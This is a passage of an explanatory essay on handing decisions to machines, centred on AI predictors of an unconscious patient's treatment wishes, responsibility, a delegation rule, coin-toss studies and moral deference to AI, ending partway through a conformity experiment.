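# Handing decisions and responsibility to machines: the motives, the arguments and the costs

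## What it means to hand a decision to a machine

Delegation means giving another person or thing the authority to make a choice that would otherwise be one's own. Patients have long delegated to doctors and legislatures to agencies, and banks, hospitals and private people now delegate to software as well. Some delegate because they do not know what to choose, others because they find choosing painful or distrust human judgement. Some hope that machines could decide well enough to end suffering and death, and some fear that people are no longer good enough to decide for themselves. Philosophers, psychologists, engineers and lawyers who write about delegation disagree most about whether delegators can hand over responsibility along with a choice, and about what the habit of delegating does to them.

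People handed over decisions long before computers existed. Classical Athens filled most of its public offices by lot, and Greek cities consulted the oracle at Delphi before founding colonies. In the late seventeenth century, Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz hoped for a symbolic language so exact that people in dispute could calculate who was right. *Artificial Intelligence* (Braun, 2019) traces AI research to a 1956 summer project at Dartmouth College, whose organisers conjectured that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence. Later came expert systems, programs that encode a specialist's knowledge, which *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes as an early attempt to delegate routine decisions to software. A slide in a 1979 IBM presentation warned against ever letting a computer make a management decision, because nobody can hold a computer accountable.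 The philosopher Trystan Goetze reproduces the slide in *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, on the Blog of the APA. Today's AI agents carry out whole tasks for users, working from vague instructions in ordinary language. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) points out that this vagueness gives them more discretion over how to do the work.

### The father on life support

A man lies unconscious in intensive care after a stroke. A ventilator keeps him alive, his doctors doubt he will wake, and he left no written instructions. His daughter must decide whether to continue life support. The hospital offers her a program that predicts what he would have wanted. It was trained on his emails, his medical records and a questionnaire he once filled in.

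In many countries the daughter must be guided by *substituted judgement*, rather than simply by what she prefers or even what she thinks best. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) splits this principle into a question and a moral claim. The question is what the patient would have decided in these circumstances if he had been able to decide. The claim is that the right decision is the one he would have made.

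Relatives often misjudge what a patient would want. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) cites a systematic review in which they did so in about a third of hypothetical scenarios. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) puts their accuracy only slightly above chance when it is unclear which treatment is medically better, which is when families most need help. Many relatives also feel guilt and doubt about their decision afterwards.

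The case is invented, but researchers have seriously proposed such a program. In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler suggested surveying a large population about imagined medical situations, finding how the answers vary with traits such as age, religion and education, and using the pattern to estimate what a given patient would want. Critics objected that such an estimate draws on facts about other people and ignores the patient's own reasons. In 2024 Earp and colleagues responded to that objection by proposing to adapt a language model (a program that learns from a large amount of text and produces text of its own) to one person's writing, treatment history and recorded choices. The model would estimate which treatment the patient would want, how sure he would have been, and how far he would have wanted his family to take part.

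Two years later, the same group (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) reported in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* that it had not yet finished or formally tested its own prototype. Other researchers had built an early one using somewhat different methods. Its average accuracy was up to 70.6 per cent, about the same as relatives are usually estimated to achieve, or a little better. That figure comes from people who could state their preferences. Nobody can check a prediction with the unconscious man, and if he recovers, his illness may have changed what he wants.

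### The parts of a decision

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided the work that a machine can take over into four kinds: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. The scheme suits a control room, where somebody has already settled the system's purpose. For a decision like the daughter's, it needs two more parts, because someone has to set the aim at the start and someone has to answer for the result at the end.

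| Part | In the father's case |
|---|---|
| Setting the aim | Taking the question to be what he would have wanted, rather than what is best for him or easiest for the family |
| Gathering facts | Learning the prognosis, and what he said or wrote about illness and dependence |
| Weighing | Setting a small chance of recovery against months of treatment he might have hated |
| Choosing | Settling on one course |
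| Acting | Withdrawing the ventilator or keeping it running |
| Answering for the result | Explaining the decision to her brother, to the hospital, perhaps to a court |

A machine can get the facts right and still favour an option that doesn't suit the person's goals. In the Los Angeles Times' *The crucial medical question that AI can't ever answer* (2026), physicians describe a retired teacher whose symptom checker had flagged an abnormal heart rhythm and favoured an invasive procedure. The teacher cared most about avoiding a long recovery and staying fit to visit grandchildren, and medication with monitoring suited those goals better. The physicians conclude that AI cannot determine what a probability means to a particular person. Their example shows only that the symptom checker had no information about the teacher's goals, and the program at the father's bedside is an attempt to supply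 that kind of information.

Alrawashdeh (2023), in *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers*, draws a related line between original decisions, which lay down rules or purposes, and derivative decisions, which apply them. A sport's governing body makes an original decision when it defines the game, and a referee makes a derivative one when judging whether a player broke the rules. Alrawashdeh would let computers make only derivative decisions, but grants that the line is often blurry. The daughter's decision at the bedside is also hard to classify. It looks derivative, because substituted judgement has already set her aim. But her father never said how small a chance of recovery he would think worth pursuing, so she has to fill in part of the standard she is supposed to apply.

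Weighing options and choosing one are also separate acts. Philosophy Talk's *Making Decisions* observes that someone who decides makes a commitment and stops deliberating. The daughter can be fairly confident that her father would have refused treatment and still not have decided anything. She could also decide without weighing anything, by tossing a coin.

### Delegation, advice, tools and routines

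A person delegates a decision to a machine when the machine's choice takes effect unless somebody steps in. A ventilator is a tool because a person chooses what it does. A machine that gives advice can do much more, including gathering and weighing the information, but its recommendation takes effect only if a person adopts it. At the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI 'heat map' driving Mayo's palliative care expansion*, a program flags hospital patients who may benefit from palliative care and prepares the referral order, but the physician still decides. Timely referrals rose by 44 per cent in a randomised trial, so advice can evidently change many decisions even when a person formally makes them.

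The same program can serve as adviser or as delegate. Funer and Hempeler report that Rid and Wendler imagined three roles for their predictor. It could advise, by aiding discussion between the family and the doctors. It could be a "weak default" that guides the decision unless a relative objects, which is delegation with a veto. Or it could be a "strong default" that everyone follows unless there is a compelling reason to think the prediction contradicts the patient's values, so a relative's objection alone would not be enough. The prediction is identical in all three roles, but they differ in what happens if the relative does nothing and in what it takes to prevent that. Hubbard and Greenblum go further, in an argument cited by Earp and colleagues, and say such programs should replace relatives if they prove more accurate and less biased.

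Formal authority can mislead in the other direction too. Suppose the hospital tells the daughter that the program only advises, and she follows its advice because she assumes its judgement is better than hers. She formally makes the choice but does little more than pass on the program's. This is *deference*, which means adopting another's judgement because it is theirs, without having grasped the reasons for it.

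Automating a routine is different again, because somebody has already made the choice in general terms and the machine applies it case by case. In *Second-Order Decisions*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2023) explains that a rule takes a lot of thought in advance and very little afterwards, whereas delegation requires little advance thought from the delegator and may leave the delegate with all the hard thinking. People can easily mistake a decision for a routine, though. When Utah started a pilot in which AI handles prescription refills, the state's Medical Licensing Board called for its immediate suspension. In a letter quoted by the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the board conceded that the task might seem innocuous but insisted that refills require a physician's authorisation for a reason. If a doctor who renews a prescription sometimes notices that the patient has changed, the refill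 involves judgement as well as clerical work.

A person *abdicates* when she gives up the other parts of a decision along with the choice itself. A daughter who delegates tells the hospital that the choice should follow her father's wishes, looks at what the program relied on, and is ready to explain to her brother why she trusted it. If she abdicates, she says "do whatever the computer says" and goes home. Sunstein notes that people sometimes want to be rid of responsibility even when whoever takes over will decide worse.

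Writers disagree about how much delegation transfers by definition. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind use the word for tasks above the level of a simple software subroutine, and they include a transfer of responsibility and accountability along with authority. *Babysitting AI Agents* defines delegation as a transfer of the authority to carry out a task. The narrower definition is the better starting point because it leaves open whether a delegator can hand over responsibility, which is one of the main questions in dispute.

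Braun remarks that decisions often reach an automated system through other people or corporate bodies, so it can be unclear who the delegator is. Hospital managers may have bought the program and made its use the default long before the daughter arrived. She also holds the choice on her father's behalf, so if she passes it to a program, she hands over authority that she has only in trust.

### Chance, and the power to take a decision back

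People also hand choices to things that don't weigh reasons at all. Stone (2014), in *Non-Reasoned Decision-Making*, distinguishes four ways to decide when a person's reasons don't single out one option: picking, randomizing, deferring and judging. Sunstein, in *Picking vs. Choosing*, credits the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser with the underlying point that choosing, in the strict sense, means taking an option because one prefers it to the others. A shopper facing identical tins of soup has no such preference, and so can only pick.

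Unlike a coin toss, the program's output depends on facts about the father. If his emails had praised people who fight to the last, a working predictor would probably give a different answer. In this thin sense the program weighs reasons. Critics say it cannot grasp the personal reasoning behind a patient's preferences. Earp and colleagues reply that this depends on what one means by understanding, but concede that such programs probably lack any subjective grasp of how things fit together. The thin sense is still enough to distinguish delegating to a program from delegating to chance, because it makes sense to ask what evidence the program's answer rests on. In practice, though, a program may do no better than a coin, as when it is right half the time on a question with two equally common answers.

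Some delegations are irrevocable, while others give the delegator a way out. In an example from *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), a proposal for giving software agents verifiable identities, Alice permits an agent to trade up to $50,000 between two set times. After the second time, the permission lapses automatically, and Alice, as the agent's owner, stays accountable.

The power to withdraw a machine's authority is little use once the machine has done something irreversible. Tomašev and colleagues treat reversibility as a property of the task, and want tighter controls on deleting a database than on drafting an email. In the bedside case, the daughter can reconsider next week if the program predicts that her father would want to continue treatment. If it predicts that he would want to stop, he will probably die soon after the doctors remove the ventilator, and she can no longer overrule the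 program.

The father might have delegated the decision himself. Earp and colleagues suggest asking patients in advance how much weight they want such a program to have. A man who signs such a form while healthy can revoke it only until he loses consciousness, which is when the program comes into use. His signature would still carry weight that a prediction lacks. Funer and Hempeler stress that an advance directive is an act of self-determination as well as evidence of what someone wants. This bears on *autonomy*, which means governing one's life by values and reasons one accepts as one's own.

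### What "responsibility" means

People assign responsibility when looking back, to settle who was at fault, and when looking ahead, to settle who has which obligations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) adds that responsibility overlaps with accountability, liability and blameworthiness. The disputes about machines are hard to follow unless readers keep these ideas distinct.

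A *forward-looking duty* is something a person ought to see to. For example, the daughter ought to find out what her father thought about being kept alive by machines. Such a duty can also arise after a harm, and can fall on someone who did not cause it. In the Blog of the APA, Goetze compares the makers and users of a decision system with the parents of a child who has misbehaved. People expect the parents to apologise, explain and put things right, even though nobody thinks the parents did it.

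*Answerability* means being the person others can ask for the reasons behind a decision. If a bank's adviser turns down an applicant, the applicant can ask why, and can take a bad answer to a supervisor or a regulator. If software turns the applicant down, there may be no one to ask.

*Blame* adds a moral reaction. Alrawashdeh, following the philosopher P. F. Strawson, ties it to attitudes such as resentment, which may be fitting towards a man who throws a punch but never towards a cat that bites. *Liability* means having to pay, repair the damage or take the punishment, and it does not require blame. In the 1990s the computer ethicist Helen Nissenbaum argued for strict liability for software developers, who would then pay for harm even if they had done nothing wrong, as makers of hazardous materials sometimes must.

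Suppose the hospital's technicians, misled by a faulty label, trained the program on another man's emails, and the doctors withdrew treatment that the father would have wanted. The hospital might be liable. The daughter would still have to answer to her brother for trusting the program, though perhaps nobody would deserve blame.

Philosophers usually hold that a person can be blamed only if she had control over what happened and was in a position to know what she was doing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists freedom from coercion as a further condition. The knowledge condition is harder to apply than the control condition, because what a person should have known changes over time. The encyclopedia describes a programmer who released an experimental computer worm, a piece of code that copies itself, which spread much faster than he had expected. It was debatable whether he had been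 negligent, because worms were new then, but nobody would accept that excuse today.

The daughter's control depends on the role the hospital gave the program. She could have objected to a weak default, though she did not, but she could have done little about a strong one. She could have known that predictors of this kind err in perhaps three cases out of ten, but she had no way of knowing about the emails. Philosophers speak of a *responsibility gap* when a machine has caused harm and nobody can fairly be held responsible for it, because no person had both enough control and enough knowledge.

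## Uncertainty: when a machine can know better and when there is nothing to know

A person who does not know what to do may be in one of three situations. She may lack the facts she needs to tell which option is better. The options may be equally good. Or she may face a *hard choice*, in which neither option is better but they are not equally good either, so a small improvement to one does not settle the choice. (People also doubt what is morally right, and philosophers disagree about whether a machine could know that.) These situations can feel identical to the person in them, but a machine's knowledge helps only when facts are missing.

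### A rule for missing facts

Suppose that a person must take one of two options and that one of them is better. Call her chance of picking the better option p, and the machine's chance q. Call the loss from a wrong pick L, and the cost of handing over c, in the same units as L. If she decides for herself, she can expect to lose (1 − p)L on average. If the machine decides, she can expect to lose (1 − q)L + c. She should delegate when that leaves her with the smaller loss, a condition that simplifies to:

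(q − p)L > c

A driver at an unmarked fork has an even chance of guessing the right road. Her phone is right 95 times in 100, a wrong turn adds 20 minutes to her trip, and looking up the route takes one minute. Using the phone cuts her chance of a wrong turn from 50% to 5%, which saves her 0.45 × 20 = 9 minutes on average, minus the minute spent looking up the route. If she drove that road every day, she would almost always choose correctly on her own, and the same phone would be no use to her.

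The cost c includes time, money, any private information the delegator has to reveal, and whatever she dislikes about not deciding for herself. It can also be negative. Someone who wants to avoid a distressing choice, such as one about life support, may reasonably prefer to leave it to a machine that is slightly less accurate than she is.

### The rule at the bedside

The daughter is applying substituted judgement, so the better option is the one her father would have chosen. Here p is the probability that she predicts his choice correctly, and q is the probability that the program does.

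Researchers estimate p by studying patients who can still answer for themselves. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes a review of 16 such studies. Patients said whether they would want treatments such as ventilation or resuscitation in imagined situations, and their surrogates, the people who would decide for them, separately predicted their answers. The review covered 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs and 19,526 paired answers, and more than nine in ten of its scenarios involved treatment needed to save or sustain life. A systematic review cited in *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* found that surrogates were right 68 per cent of the time. If q is the 70.6 per cent that Earp and colleagues give for the early prototype, q − p is 0.026, so the daughter should delegate only if what she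 loses by handing over the decision is less than 2.6 per cent of what she would lose by getting her father's wishes wrong.

Other published figures vary widely. Among the studies reviewed in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, the median agreement between patients and surrogates was 71 per cent, with a range of 33 to 100. Estranged relatives, friends and court-designated surrogates often do no better than chance, according to *Predicting patient reported outcome measures*. By contrast, in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025), 15 people trained a language-model agent to decide about resuscitation on their behalf. They agreed with 86.7 per cent of the agent's choices across five scenarios, which ranged from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life.

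| Who would otherwise decide | p | Program | q | Gain from delegating, before costs, as a share of L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical surrogate | 0.68 | Early prototype | 0.706 | 2.6% |
| Median surrogate in the dementia studies | 0.71 | Early prototype | 0.706 | −0.4% |
| Surrogate who does no better than chance | 0.50 | Early prototype | 0.706 | 20.6% |
| Typical surrogate | 0.68 | Agent trained by the patient | 0.867 | 18.7% |

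The figures come from different patients and different scenarios, so gaps of two or three points mean little. The large gaps suggest that the case for delegating is strongest for patients who have nobody close to them, or who trained a program while they were well. But a test with 15 volunteers is very small, and the father had not trained a program.

A divided family also has a low p. Earp and colleagues open their proposal with the case of a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state, whose husband and parents strongly disagree about what she would have wanted. If nobody has grounds to trust one side over the other, the family can do no better than an even chance. But the program may be less accurate than usual in such a case, since a patient whose family disagrees about her is probably harder to predict.

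For a single relative like the daughter, the gain from handing over the decision is small. It changes the outcome only when she and the program disagree. If their errors are unrelated, a relative who is right 68 per cent of the time and a program that is right 70.6 per cent of the time will disagree in about 43 cases out of 100. The program will be right in about 23 of those and the relative in about 20. So when they disagree, she has little more reason to trust the program than her own judgement. When they agree, they are right about 84 per cent of the time. That is a good reason for confidence, but she could also get it by consulting the program and making the decision herself.

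Accuracy can also be high simply because most patients want the same thing. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, surrogates for 200 patients predicted what the patients would choose in imagined strokes, and were right 76.5 per cent of the time overall. They did best, at 96 per cent, on whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted it, so a program that answered "yes" for everyone would have scored 97.5 per cent. On whether the patient would join one kind of clinical trial, where opinion was more divided, the surrogates did no better than chance. A family needs a predictor most when the patient differs from the majority, and an overall accuracy figure does not show how well a program predicts for such patients.

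The rule also assumes that all errors are equally bad. Suppose a relative makes 32 errors in 100 cases, half wrongly stopping treatment and half wrongly continuing it, while a program makes 29 errors, all wrongly stopping it. If wrongly stopping treatment is twice as bad as wrongly continuing it, the relative's errors add up to 48 units of loss and the program's to 58, so the program does more harm even though it is more accurate.

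The daughter also has to estimate her own p, and her feeling of certainty is a poor guide. *Prediction of life-story narrative* cites a study of African-American dialysis patients in which only 35 per cent of surrogates shared the patient's goals for the end of life, and agreement was largely unrelated to how confident the surrogates felt. Talking in advance may not help much either. According to *I Wish I Knew*, such conversations seem only to make surrogates less likely to answer that they don't know. But one study in the dementia review linked prior discussion to markedly higher accuracy.

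As for c, *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had already decided for someone else. Twenty-one supported the idea of a predictor, but many wanted to control how it was used, and some feared that hospitals would use it to deny expensive care or that it would be biased against minorities. The other five would not use one because they had decided by what was best for the patient. They objected to the aim of predicting preferences, so improving q would not answer their objection. Some of the "errors" in the accuracy studies may also come from surrogates who, like these five, were not trying to predict what the patient would choose.

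### Ties, and travellers lost in a forest

In a tie neither pick is wrong, so L is zero and the machine's accuracy makes no difference. Any device will do, so the cheapest is best. Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser's *Picking and Choosing* (1977) gives three conditions for this position: a person cannot have both options, is indifferent between them, and would rather have either than neither. The donkey in the old philosophical puzzle meets all three, but it starves between two equally attractive piles of hay because it waits for a reason to prefer one instead of just picking.

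Ties between people need more care. If a hospital has one bed and two patients with equal claims, the two choices are equally good. But a program that broke every such tie in favour of the younger patient would disadvantage older patients as a group, which a lottery would not do.

In practice, some cases of missing facts are very like ties. In his *Discourse on the Method* (1637), René Descartes advised travellers lost in a forest to keep walking as straight as they could in one direction, and not to change it for slight reasons, even if they had chosen it by chance. They might not arrive where they wanted, but they would probably end up somewhere better than the middle of a forest. One direction is the shortest way out, but if the travellers have no clue which, and nobody they could ask knows more, then p and q are equal and they gain nothing by asking. Keeping to one direction does help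 them, because a traveller who chooses again at every clearing may walk in circles.

The Austrian philosopher and economist Otto Neurath took up this example in a 1913 essay, *The Lost Wanderers of Descartes and the Auxiliary Motive*. Descartes had meant his advice for practical life and hoped to reach certainty in theory. Neurath thought that people have to proceed on incomplete knowledge in both. When their knowledge can't settle which of several options to choose, they need an *auxiliary motive*, such as drawing lots, which has no bearing on the merits of the options but lets them act. Omens and oracles once served this purpose for people who believed that such signs revealed something. Neurath criticised the modern habit of insisting on a reason when there is none left to find, which he called pseudorationalism, and held that a true rationalist recognises the limits of insight.

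A family could use a bedside program that did no better than a coin as an auxiliary motive. They could also use a coin, which nobody would mistake for a source of knowledge about the father. A family that took the program's percentage for insight would be relying on an oracle in the way Neurath described. His remedy of drawing lots also has a limit, because people who draw lots before they have finished looking miss facts they could have found.

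### Hard choices

The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that in many of the choices people agonise over, the options are *on a par*, which she regards as a fourth way for options to compare, besides better, worse and equal. In her view, people making these choices are not ignorant of which option is better, because neither is. In one of her examples, someone is torn between becoming an investment banker and becoming a graphic artist. The bank then offers another $500 a month. If the two careers had been equally good, the extra money would have made banking better, but the person may well be as torn as before. Chang concludes that the careers were not equally good and that neither was better.

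This argument alone does not rule out ignorance, because someone who does not know which career would suit her would also stay torn after the raise. Chang replies that some choices would remain hard even for a person who knew everything relevant, though nobody has ever been in that position to confirm this. Another philosopher, John Broome, instead thinks that "better than" may be vague, as "bald" is, so that in some cases it is neither true nor false that one career is better. The two accounts have much the same consequence for delegation, because under both there is no definite fact about which option is better for a machine to discover. If there is no better option, then q, the chance of picking it, has no meaning. The rule gives a gain of zero for a tie, but here it cannot be applied, even though the options differ greatly and the person cares very much which one she gets.

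Chang believes that when the reasons on each side of a hard choice have run out, a person can settle it by committing to one option, and that the commitment gives her a new reason for that option. By committing to art, for example, she can make art the better life for her. Chang calls it drifting when someone goes along with whatever other people reward, and has said that she drifted into law herself before she became a philosopher.

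Chang applies this to machines in *Human in the Loop!* (2024). Designers usually assume, when they build systems, that one option must be better than, worse than or equal to another. Such a system will rank options that are on a par, and its user may never learn that she faced a hard choice. Chang wants machines to recognise these cases and return them to people, who can then commit to an option.

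One objection is that commitment can come after the selection. A woman could let a program pick between two careers and then commit wholeheartedly to the one it picked. People do the same with many things they never selected, such as their siblings and their native language. Chang could answer that the woman's commitment settled the matter and that the program only presented an option. That seems right, but it supports a narrower conclusion than Chang's. A person must make the commitment herself, but what made the selection matters much less, provided that she knows it was arbitrary and feels free to reject it.

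Nobody at the father's bedside can commit on his behalf in this way. Earp and colleagues point out that such decisions often have no medically superior option and depend on how the patient would weigh the risks and benefits. If continuing and stopping were on a par for him, there would be no better option for the program to find. It might still predict which he would have chosen, since people's commitments often follow from their character and their past. q would then still have a meaning, as the chance that the prediction is correct, but only because substituted judgement replaces the question of what is better for him with the question of what he would have done. If even he could not have said in advance what he would choose, that question may have no answer either.

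### Leaving it to a coin

If people really face ties or hard choices, those whom chance sends one way should do about as well, on average, as those sent the other way. Levitt (2020), in *Heads or Tails*, tested this with decisions that nobody could ethically force on people. In 2013 he opened a website for people struggling with a decision. They chose a question, such as whether to quit a job or end a relationship, and the site tossed a simulated coin. Heads usually meant making the change, and tails meant making no change for at least two months. Users could opt for the best of three tosses, and more than half did. Levitt collected 22,511 usable tosses, including 2,186 about quitting a job and 1,686 about breaking up, and surveyed the participants two and six months later. About 30 per cent also named a friend or relative whom he could ask.

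After two months, about 63 per cent of respondents had done what the coin indicated, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Heads raised the proportion who reported a change by about 25 percentage points across all questions and by 11 points for the important ones. Even among people who had been certain they would make the change, fewer than half did so after tails.

Levitt then used the coin toss to estimate the effect of the change itself. People who choose to quit differ in many ways from people who stay, but luck alone decided who got heads. He divided the difference in happiness between the heads and tails groups by the difference in the share who made the change. For important decisions, those who changed because of the coin were about 2.2 points happier on a ten-point scale after six months, with a standard error of 0.65. He found no clear effect after two months, and none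 for minor decisions such as dyeing one's hair.

Levitt concludes that people may be too cautious about major changes. His participants thought their options were evenly balanced, but they were missing the fact that change was better on average for people in their position. Always making the change would have served them better than the coin did.

However, the estimate depends on a small group. Only about one person in nine changed an important decision because of the coin, and Levitt attributes to them the whole difference in happiness between everyone who got heads and everyone who got tails. This turns a difference of about a quarter of a point into an estimate of 2.2 points. The estimate for quitting a job is 5.2 points (standard error 2.3), which is hard to believe on a ten-point scale. The method also assumes that the coin affected happiness only through the decision. The estimate would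 be wrong if people who got heads but made no change felt worse for ignoring the coin, or if people who got tails felt let down.

The participants were self-selected in several ways. Most came through media associated with *Freakonomics*, Levitt's popular economics brand, and they tended to be young, male and highly educated. They were already stuck on a decision and liked the idea of tossing a coin for it, and Levitt had made clear that he hoped they would follow the coin. Those who did were more likely to answer his surveys, which he thinks may account for about a fifth of the coin's apparent influence on important decisions at two months, and more at six. He grants that other people would follow a coin less often. He is less worried about the happiness result. He argues that if his participants were just people who put off obvious changes, they should have been happier within two months,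 and they were not. But his two-month estimate is too imprecise to rule out a gain of a point and a half.

Dwenger, Kübler and Weizsäcker (2014), in *Flipping a Coin*, looked for the same willingness among people who had not volunteered to toss a coin. Applicants for medicine and related subjects at German universities had to rank their preferred universities separately for several admission procedures. One procedure reserved up to a fifth of places for applicants with the best school grades, and in another the universities applied their own criteria. An applicant who puts Heidelberg first on one list and Berlin first on the other partly leaves the choice between them to the system. Of 224,016 first-time applicants, 64 per cent submitted lists that differed.

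Many had good tactical reasons to submit different lists, because the procedure for top grades could penalise an honest ranking. Dwenger and colleagues therefore kept only the 8,508 applicants for whom both lists mattered and who had no tactical reason to vary them. Of these, 14 per cent still submitted different lists. In the three application rounds with outcome data, 66.1 per cent of such applicants got their first choice, whereas 86.9 per cent would have got it by submitting the same list twice. This comparison treats the list for the universities' own procedure as the applicants' true preference, but using the other list makes the loss larger.

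Under the delegation rule, this looks like a mistake. An applicant who knows which university she prefers has a p of 1, so a random choice can only be worse. Leaving the decision to chance makes sense only if c is well below zero, meaning that she would accept worse prospects to avoid choosing. Dwenger and colleagues favour this kind of explanation, but concede that they cannot rule out mistaken beliefs about a complicated system.

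The researchers also ran experiments simple enough to leave little room for confusion. In one, 69 students in a Berlin lecture chose twice between two sets of shopping vouchers, knowing that the first choice had a 60 per cent chance of counting and the second a 40 per cent chance. Anyone with a preference should have chosen the same set both times, but 28 per cent did not. Indifference alone does not explain this, because 81 per cent of students who chose only once took the more popular set, compared with 64 per cent of students making the second of two choices. In another experiment, students could explicitly choose a lottery between two vouchers, and 53 per cent did.

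The prizes were small and similar in value, and only one student in ten or twenty received one, so the students had little at stake. The willingness to randomise also varied between groups. When participants had to rank four prizes on two lists, 40 per cent of students submitted different lists, but only 15 per cent of the readers of a research institute's magazine did. In the published version of *Flipping a coin*, Dwenger, Kübler and Weizsäcker (2018) added a survey of university applicants and concluded that the random allocations were intentional. An applicant who intentionally reversed a ranking could still have seen the two universities as tied, found them too different to rank, or had a favourite but not wanted to be the person who chose it.

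## Letting a machine judge what is right

A person can have all the facts she needs and still not know what she ought to do. A transplant committee, for example, might have one kidney and two patients who would benefit from it equally. One of them drank heavily for years, which damaged his kidneys, and has since stopped. A doctor on the committee knows all this but is unsure whether the patient's drinking should count against him, and she wonders whether a machine could judge that better than she can.

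The argument for deferring to the machine has five premises:

1. Some answers to moral questions are better than others.
2. Some judges reach the better answers more often than others do.
3. A machine could be a more reliable moral judge than the doctor.
4. She could recognise that it was.
5. People should adopt the judgement of anyone they have good reason to think more reliable than themselves.

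If all five are true, she should defer. Most people already reason this way about medicine and navigation, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to explain what is different about morality.

### Whether there are better answers

*Moral realists* hold that some things are right or wrong whatever anybody thinks of them. If so, slavery was wrong even in societies where almost everyone accepted it, and a machine could in principle be right about the kidney when the whole committee was wrong. Other philosophers deny realism in several ways. *Error theorists* think that people who make moral claims are trying to describe such facts, but that none exist. If so, there is no moral fact about the kidney for the machine to get right. *Relativists* think that moral claims are true only relative to the standards of a person or a society. *Expressivists* think that people who call something wrong are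 expressing an attitude to it.

Much of the argument survives without moral realism, because people often fail by their own standards. Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) note in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence* that racist intuitions distort the judgements even of people committed to equality. They also note that outbreaks of plague in India and Zaire in the 1990s led to military quarantines, while HIV, tuberculosis and malaria did not, although they cause more illness and death. A relativist can therefore say that a machine judges better than a doctor if it applies her standards more consistently than she does. But some moral questions may be hard choices, in which no answer is better than the others.

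In 1952 the philosopher Roderick Firth proposed that a moral statement is a claim about how an *ideal observer* would react. This observer knows every non-moral fact, can hold them all in mind at once, has no stake in the matter, is dispassionate and consistent, and is otherwise a normal person. Critics objected that nobody fits the description. Giubilini and Savulescu reply that software could come closer to it than people do.

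When Peter Singer defended the idea of moral experts in 1972, he had a more modest kind of expert in mind. He pointed out that someone who wonders whether to eat meat should find out how much animals can suffer, how farmers treat them and how a vegetarian diet affects human health, and then combine those facts with her moral views. Software could do much of the fact-finding. But the doctor on the transplant committee already has the facts and is stuck on how to weigh them.

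### Checking a moral expert

Anyone can check a weather forecast by waiting for the weather, and researchers can test a program like the one at the father's bedside on patients who can still speak. But nobody has a set of correct answers to the question about drinking and kidneys. If the doctor grades the machine's verdicts against her own, it can get a perfect score only by agreeing with her, in which case she learns nothing from it.

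Giubilini and Savulescu discuss a similar difficulty, the *bootstrapping problem*, with drugs that might improve people's moral character. Someone who had taken such a drug would have no independent way to tell whether it had worked. Giubilini and Savulescu think an external adviser is easier to assess than a change in one's own mind. But they admit that this does not solve the problem, because a user would judge the advice by the same criteria she had given the machine.

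The doctor can partly check the machine's judgement by looking for factual mistakes, contradictory verdicts on similar cases, and signs that it favours its maker. These checks could disqualify a bad machine, but a well-informed and consistent one might pass them all and still have terrible values.

She might also test the machine on moral questions she feels sure about, and trust it on the others if it does well. Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, show how this could mislead her. They gave 12 language models cases very like hers, adapted from an earlier study of people. They tested seven of the models both with and without extended reasoning, which made 19 configurations. On a five-point scale, the models rated patients' responsibility for habits such as heavy drinking at 4.43 on average, and people had rated it at 4.42.

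When asked who should get the kidney, 67.6 per cent of the people chose the patient with no such habit. Models that reasoned at length chose that patient only 9.4 per cent of the time, and the other models did so 24.7 per cent of the time. Most models chose random selection instead. On a seven-point scale, the models rated their agreement that it would be unfair to decide by the patient's behaviour at 5.6, compared with 3.9 for the people. Some models chose at random even though they had rated the patient with the habit highly responsible. Hosseini and colleagues read the reasoning behind those choices and found that most of it acknowledged his responsibility, then set it aside in the name of fairness.

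The models' answers about responsibility did not fully match people's either. They put less blame on the patient for missing out on the kidney. They also held him much less responsible if he had had no access to information about the risks, which made little difference to people's answers.

These results don't show that the models were wrong, because ethicists disagree about whether past behaviour should count, and a majority of survey participants cannot settle the question. But a doctor who had tested the models only on whether patients are responsible for their habits would have found near-perfect agreement on average and still not known how the models would allocate the kidney.

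The same results raise a problem for anyone who wants to use human judgements to build a better judge. *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, 2021) uses kidney allocation as the test case for a method of building human morality into AI while correcting for ignorance, confusion and bias. Anyone using this method must decide whether people's preference for the patient who never drank is a bias to remove or a judgement to keep, which is the question the doctor wanted the machine to answer.

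### Coming round to the machine's view

Hindsight can also be used to test who is the better moral judge. In *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014), the philosopher David Enoch describes having to decide whether to support a war. He has tended to favour wars at first and later come to agree with a friend who opposed them. He can recognise his friend as the better judge without an independent way to check who was right, because on later, calmer reflection he keeps agreeing with him.

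The doctor could give a machine the same kind of trial. It would work only if she came to agree with the machine for good reasons, and a machine that produces arguments might persuade her to accept bad verdicts too. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people go along with moral verdicts most of them would normally reject. The study adapted Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, in which participants heard a whole group give a wrong answer before giving their own.

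The researchers divided 165 participants in Russia into four groups of about 41 and asked them to judge 18 dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one life to save several. One group joined a video call with six actors who, on 12 of the dilemmas, all gave an answer that went against the usual moral view. A second group heard the same answers from a prerecorded robotic voice that they believed was an AI. For a third group, the voice added a sentence or two of justification. The fourth group answered without hearing anyone else's answers.

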